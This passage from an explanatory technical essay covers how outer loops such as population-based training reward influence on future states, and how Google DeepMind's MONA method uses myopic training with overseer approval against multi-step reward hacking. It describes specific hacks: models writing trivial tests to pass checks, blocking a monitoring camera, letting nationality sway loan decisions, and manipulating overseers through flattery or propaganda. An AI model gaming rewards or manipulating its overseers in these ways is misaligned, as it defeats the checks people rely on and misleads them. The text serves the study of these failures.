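- It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their policy parameters.
- It randomly changes every learner's training settings, such as the learning rate.

In the game, each learner's own myopic update lowers its probability of cooperating. But if one learner cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%, their average rewards are −0.05 and −0.45, so PBT tends to copy the first. Each learner earns its rewards in states that its own past actions produced, so comparing these averages accounts for the policy's effect on future states, although no formula in the program contains $\nabla d$.

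Krueger and colleagues tested PBT on the game and on a task where the learner predicts two random numbers. In that task, a second prediction above 0.5 makes the first number easier to predict at the next step. PBT scored each learner by its reward or loss on the last step of the interval. REINFORCE in the game and ordinary gradient descent in the prediction task almost never learned to sacrifice present performance for later gains without an outer loop, but they often did with PBT and a large population.

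The prediction result has the same explanation as the game. If the first number usually varies enough, learners that keep exaggerating the second prediction have a lower average loss. The outer loop therefore favours them, even though gradient descent pulls every learner back towards 0.

The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations produced more of the future-shaping behaviour because they are more likely to contain a learner with unusually good long-run results for PBT to copy. Shorter intervals between PBT steps also produced more of it, because PBT acts more often and the myopic updates have less time to undo its changes.

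PBT produced cooperation even at $T = 1$, when each score is a single reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT responds to the same correlation as the Q-learner: an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it also gets the point for that earlier cooperation.

They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and have no inner loop. One switches to defecting and earns ½ while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it onto a second agent. At the next step, the copy earns ½, but the original earns −½. If we continue the example, both defectors earn −½ at the third step and PBT starts to replace them with cooperators. By the sixth step, all five agents cooperate again.

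Cooperation is harder to establish. A single cooperator among defectors earns −1 at its first step, the lowest score, so PBT immediately overwrites it. In the experiments, however, the agents began with random parameters, and about half would have favoured cooperation from the start.

In a further experiment, Krueger and colleagues isolated the effect of a longer time scale by replacing PBT with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the parameters to increase total reward over the last $T$ steps. This outer loop led to cooperation only when $T$ was above 1. An outer loop can therefore bring later effects back into learning without a competing population, as long as it adds up rewards over several steps.

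### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and rotate the learners through them. Each learner acts in one copy, collects one reward and moves on. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

With swapping, a learner's actions still influence later states, but a competitor gets the benefit. A learner that cooperates in the game still gives up half a point, but the next learner in that copy receives the full point. If the learners that cooperate 90% and 10% of the time arrive in equally good states on average, the more cooperative one now scores 0.4 less than the other, whereas it scored 0.4 more without swapping.

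Context swapping brought the behaviour close to the baseline in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also worked for the Q-learner, which never ended up cooperating more than half the time.

It did not work in a simulated news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing a user an article increases their interest in similar ones, and users who like what they see are more likely to come back. A small neural network learns to predict which article each user will click, and its predictions determine which article appears at the top. Any recommender changes its audience under the simulation's rules, so the experiment tested whether an outer loop makes the change faster or larger.

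Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, both with and without PBT, which selected for accuracy every 10 steps. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A more accurate recommender might change its audience more for other reasons, so they also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. PBT caused less change than the baseline at low accuracy and more change only above 60% accuracy. They conclude that only relatively strong learners pick up the incentive. The results were similar in variants of the simulation, as long as the audience started out evenly mixed and its make-up changed faster than its interests.

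Adding context swapping to PBT had no significant effect on the speed or size of these changes. Without PBT, context swapping mainly slowed learning. The copies of the news service start with the same users but diverge, so the best recommendations in one copy may be poor in another. Real groups of users would differ in the same way, which limits where developers could use the method.

### Selection outside the toy experiments

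These are toy results from 2020, and no direct replication seems to have appeared. They show that an outer loop can reward influence on future states, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

The outer loop can be people choosing which model to keep. Suppose a company trains several myopic recommenders, gives each its own group of users, and after a month keeps the one with the most clicks. A version whose early recommendations made its users click more later in the month is more likely to be kept, although no single update rewarded it for that. This is why LawZero's rule of consequence-invariance covers the choice between saved models.

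When a language model trains on tasks it generates itself, a model must be chosen after each round to carry into the next, as Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selection Is Not Learning*. Several existing systems choose tasks that look learnable and then keep every resulting update. Yang and colleagues instead freeze the updated model and keep it only if it beats the current one on fresh questions. This kind of selection might reward a model for shaping its future test, but only if the questions depend on the model's earlier outputs.

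Selection can also be too noisy to detect small advantages. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures how much a newly accepted version's apparent gain exceeds its real gain. In the first round, the average excess was 9.1 percentage points with 16 test items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. With only 16 items, a loop could easily select a lucky version over one with a small real advantage, including an advantage from shaping later data.

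An outer loop also doesn't always help. *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help* (2026) notes that outer loops can optimise objectives that the inner loop's gradient can't directly serve, as PBT did in the game. It proposes first trying alternatives that take little compute, and skipping the outer loop if a simple one-off calculation achieves at least 90% of the best gain from any of them. This test ruled out the outer loop in both cases the paper analyses. All three papers examine whether selection improves performance, but even when it does, part of the improvement could come from changes in the data.

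## Can the reward itself carry future effects back in?

A myopic update credits each action only with its immediate reward, but the mathematics doesn't limit what that reward can measure. If an overseer scores each action by how useful it will be later, an agent can learn to plan ahead even with a discount factor of zero and no critic or outer loop.

In the game against one's own past, cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. If an overseer adds a forecast $f$ of that later gain to the reward for cooperating, the average myopic update is $f - \tfrac12$. If the overseer forecasts the full point, the update is $+\tfrac12$, the true gradient of average reward. If the overseer forecasts no gain, the update is $-\tfrac12$ and the agent learns to defect. The agent learns to cooperate whenever the forecast is above half a point.

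More generally, if the reward at every step equals the action value under the current policy, the average myopic update becomes

$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$$

which is the policy gradient for average reward. The reward now depends on the policy parameters, because $Q$ does, and we saw that such a dependence normally adds a term to the gradient. The learner omits that term because it treats each reward as a fixed number. Here the omission is correct, since the ordinary policy gradient holds $Q$ fixed too.

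In this limiting case, a discount of zero does not remove any future effects. In an interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind about a training method of this kind, Filan (2025) points out that an overseer whose approval equals the action value is just doing normal reinforcement learning. Whether a myopic method differs from normal reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the overseer's forecast contains.

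### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The method they discussed is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In each state, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for rewards at later steps unless a critic or outer loop reintroduces it.

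MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step if the high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap. The first step usually earns nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces it through the cross-step terms, but MONA reinforces it only if the overseer approves. The overseer only has to see no reason to prefer the step to honest work, and doesn't have to recognise it as the start of a hack.

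An agent trained this way can still do better than its overseer. In the two-step example, where only "up, up" earns a reward, suppose the overseer would choose up half the time in each state and so earn 0.25 on average. The overseer scores the first action by the average reward they would earn from the resulting state, which is 0.5 after up and 0 after down. The agent therefore learns to choose up in the first state. In the second state, up earns 1 immediately, so the agent learns to choose it there too. It then earns 1 every time, whereas a perfect imitator of the overseer would average 0.25.

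Farquhar and colleagues prove this more generally. If the approval is the value of the next state under an expert's policy, an agent that maximises the MONA reward in every state does at least as well as the expert. If the approval instead uses the value under an optimal policy, the agent is optimal. Optimal here means optimal for the reward the designers wrote down, so if a hack earns the most reward, this approval trains the agent to hack.

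### The three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Within each environment, both methods received the same rewards at each step but differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another copy of the model rates the tests for validity and correctness, and the program's reward depends on how many of the tests it passes. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

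They ran each method with ten random seeds. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which a program could pass without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests not used in training. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

A made-up example shows why. The reward for the tests has one-tenth the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose the rater gives thorough tests a score of 1 and trivial tests 0.9, and that the agent's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones:

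| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thorough tests** | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Trivial tests** | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals when it updates the first step, so it favours trivial tests by 0.39. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, so it favours thorough ones by 0.01.

Filan asks why MONA agents don't write trivial tests anyway, since such tests are correct and the rater's instructions mention only validity and correctness. If trivial and comprehensive tests earned the same score, MONA wouldn't push the agent towards either, and its behaviour would depend on what it tended to do before training. Lindner replies that the rater probably has some bias towards more comprehensive tests, and he thinks this is the main reason the hack didn't appear. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness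 alone. Lindner considers the imperfect rater a reasonable model of a person who finds repetitive tests odd without seeing exactly what is wrong with them.

In the second environment, the language model processes a loan application and then decides on it. The model had instructions to ignore the applicant's nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning with five seeds still produced decisions that depended on nationality, while MONA did not.

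The third environment is the Camera Dropbox gridworld, where the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in a second box and earn more.

The researchers had to construct an approval signal because the immediate reward doesn't account for later effects. They trained a policy that pushes in only one box and used its state values as approval. Lindner explains that these values are based on the flawed reward, which gives a point for every box, but they include only the reward this one-box policy would collect. Blocking the camera doesn't bring that policy closer to its goal, so the step gets no extra approval. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera.

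Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in this environment with PPO. Heath reports the rates from the data they released:

| | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary reinforcement learning** | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| **MONA with exact approval** | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm the original comparison using the original runs, not new training runs at the same scale, so they don't independently replicate the result.

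Random errors in the approval did less damage than Lindner expected. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer window to perform well, but some window lengths still gave good performance without hacking. Lindner regards random noise as fairly benign, because a dangerous strategy is probably subtle and hard to find by chance. A consistent bias towards steps that prepare a hack would be more worrying, and he considers it an open question whether real overseers have one.

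The team also tried an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes explored this but never settled on it, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues think problems with the learning set-up were the most likely cause. Lindner says the team had also hoped for more realistic demonstrations, and that nobody would build a coding agent quite like the one in the first experiment.

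### Approval based on outcomes

MONA failed to prevent multi-step reward hacking in one variant of the loan experiment. Instead of asking a model to judge the first step, the researchers let a frozen model take the second step and used the score of its decision as the approval for the first. Although the agent got no credit for its own later rewards, and so had no incentive to coordinate with its future self, it had an incentive to influence the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions.

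The action value splits into the immediate reward and the value of the next state. The frozen model's score is a sample of that next-state value under the frozen model's policy. Adding the score to the first reward puts the action's effect on future states back into the update, except that the frozen model makes the later choices instead of the agent. If the frozen model responds to the agent's first step much as the agent would, the update is close to the ordinary one.

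Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible ways of setting approval in a rough order, from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer sets the approval | What the approval can reward |
|---|---|
| **1.** Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Actions that help the overseer's own plan |
| **2.** Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Actions whose usefulness the overseer can foresee |
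| **3.** Consults a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | Also actions that only the predictor expects to succeed, perhaps by unwanted means |
| **4.** Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the resulting reward | Also actions that lead the overseer to complete a hack unknowingly |
| **5.** Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
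| **6.** Plays the task out in the real environment and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised. Their main experiments used it, and the failed loan variant is an example of the fourth. They support the order mostly by argument and leave testing the whole range in a realistic setting to future work.

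The range also shows why rating every step isn't enough. Developers often give a language model a reward for each step of its reasoning, a practice called process supervision, and train it to maximise the sum of those rewards. A step with a slightly lower rating can still increase the sum by raising the ratings of later steps. In the coding experiment, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning received a separate reward for the tests and still learned to write trivial ones.

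### Approval learned from examples

Exact values for a well-behaved policy are available in a small gridworld but not in most real tasks, so Heath replaced them with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers, trained on steps sampled from recorded runs, estimate the probabilities that a step belongs to intended behaviour and that it belongs to a hack. The step's reward is the first probability minus the second.

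In the best run with learned approval, Heath observed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. Most configurations were run only once.

An agent that rarely completes its task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Heath acknowledges that hacking might have been absent only because the approval was too weak to teach the agent anything coherent. With longer training, performance could improve or hacking could reappear.

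### What the causal theorem establishes

Farquhar and colleagues make their central claim precise with a causal influence diagram, a chart in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. Following earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they say an agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. A diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through the variable, to a reward included in the agent's objective.

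In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the immediate state and, through it, later states. Each state leads to a reward that counts in the objective, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for an action count when the agent chooses it. The theorem therefore holds that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward.

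Since approval is on this list, the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action, whether or not the action deserves it, but no incentive to prepare to manipulate the overseer at a later step.

The result also assumes that approval depends only on the immediate state, as shown in the diagram. If the overseer waits to see what happens before approving, later states affect the approval. That adds a path from the action through the later states to the objective, and the incentive to control those states returns.

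A perfect forecast adds no such path, because the overseer makes it before anything happens. The theorem still holds, but the agent may learn everything that ordinary reinforcement learning would have taught it, as in the limiting case where approval equals the action value. In Camera Dropbox, if the overseer foresaw the extra points from blocking the camera and counted them in the approval, the agent would learn to block it. It would do so even though it had no control incentive on the later states in the formal sense. The theorem excludes credit for actual later outcomes, but preventing this behaviour depends on the overseer's judgement.

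Farquhar and colleagues also looked for a theorem about behaviour but didn't find one they could prove without strong assumptions. One obstacle is that looking further ahead doesn't always increase total reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, while the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path, for a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second, for a total of −91, and one that looks three steps ahead takes the first again. Similarly, a short-sighted agent can carry out a long reward hack by accident if the preparation happens to be well rewarded early on. They consider this much less dangerous than deliberately optimising for the hack, but the possibility prevented them from proving that myopic training rules out any particular class of hacks.

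### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo had already argued in a 2020 post, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, that a useful forecast would bring back the danger. Filan retells Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. The imagined book contains pro-AI propaganda, but the overseer likes it, perhaps because the propaganda is persuasive or the book would sell well, and so approves the first paragraph. Training has then rewarded the first step of a manipulative plan, even though no later reward was credited to that step.

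The objection also has a mathematical side. Let $M(s,a)$ be any approval function for a myopic learner, and define an ordinary reward by

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

For an agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, the best action value is the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the best action value in the next state. If we substitute $M$ for the action values, the two terms with $\gamma$ cancel and leave $M(s,a)$. The far-sighted agent with reward $R$ and the myopic agent with approval $M$ therefore have the same best actions. A discount factor of zero can't by itself make an agent's behaviour safe, because some far-sighted training would favour the same behaviour.

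The two kinds of training still differ in risk, because mistakes spread differently. If a reward function overvalues one state, ordinary reinforcement learning credits every earlier action that helped the agent get there, whereas myopic training reinforces only the action that the overseer overrated. But this protection depends on the overseer's mistakes being independent of each other. In Ngo's example, the overseer may imagine the same attractive book after every paragraph, so that one misjudgement raises the approval for the whole sequence.

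Lindner accepts that the best policy under myopic training could still hack its reward over many steps, but argues that training is unlikely to find such a policy. The early steps of a hack usually look strange for the task, so an overseer will tend to rate them below ordinary progress, even without understanding them. In that case, training doesn't reward the agent for moving gradually towards the hack.

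Filan replies with a story that he admits is unrealistic. An AI designs chemicals, and by accident one of them would make the overseer slightly woozy and happy. The overseer imagines taking it and giving a thumbs-up, treats that as a good sign, and approves of the design now. A slightly stronger chemical would then get slightly more approval, so the overseer rewards each step towards the hack. Lindner agrees that the story works and describes the problem as outcome reward leaking into the approval.

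By the end of the discussion they agree that MONA fails when the overseer foresees the high reward at the end of a hack but not the bad means the agent will use to get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve of the hack's first step because of it, and one who foresees both the reward and the means can reject the plan.

Lindner thinks this combination is unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market. Filan offers delegation as a counterexample, in which an AI sets up a company or a computer program to pursue a target, and the overseer correctly predicts that either of these will hit the target but can't tell how. Lindner replies that approving such a step again brings the outcome reward forward, and says the team has no general method for avoiding this. Their disagreement is partly empirical, since it depends on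 how often overseers are in this position, which none of the experiments measured.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves in place

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so approval based on their forecasts would have discouraged it.

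Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this example counts heavily against MONA, because Lee thought hard about the move when he saw it and the commentators soon began to see its point. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, to see how far the student can surpass its overseer. Lindner is optimistic, because he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. He concedes that approval takes a lot of work to produce, but notes that in some experiments it also helped agents discover good first steps sooner.

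Hacks that fit inside a single step are still possible under MONA. A chatbot can still earn approval by flattering its user in one reply. In the coding experiment, the agent occasionally wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test, and a penalty for long programs limited this. The case for MONA rests on the assumption that overseers can find and fix single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead them in a single step.

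For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring before resorting to MONA. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect or correct, though they thought it might be useful sooner where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

Removing the reward for long-term plans doesn't guarantee that a model has none. It could acquire long-term aims from other parts of its training, such as character training, and then pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never rewarded. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even when the episodes are short. MONA can fit this description, because its approval rewards each short step for its long-term usefulness.
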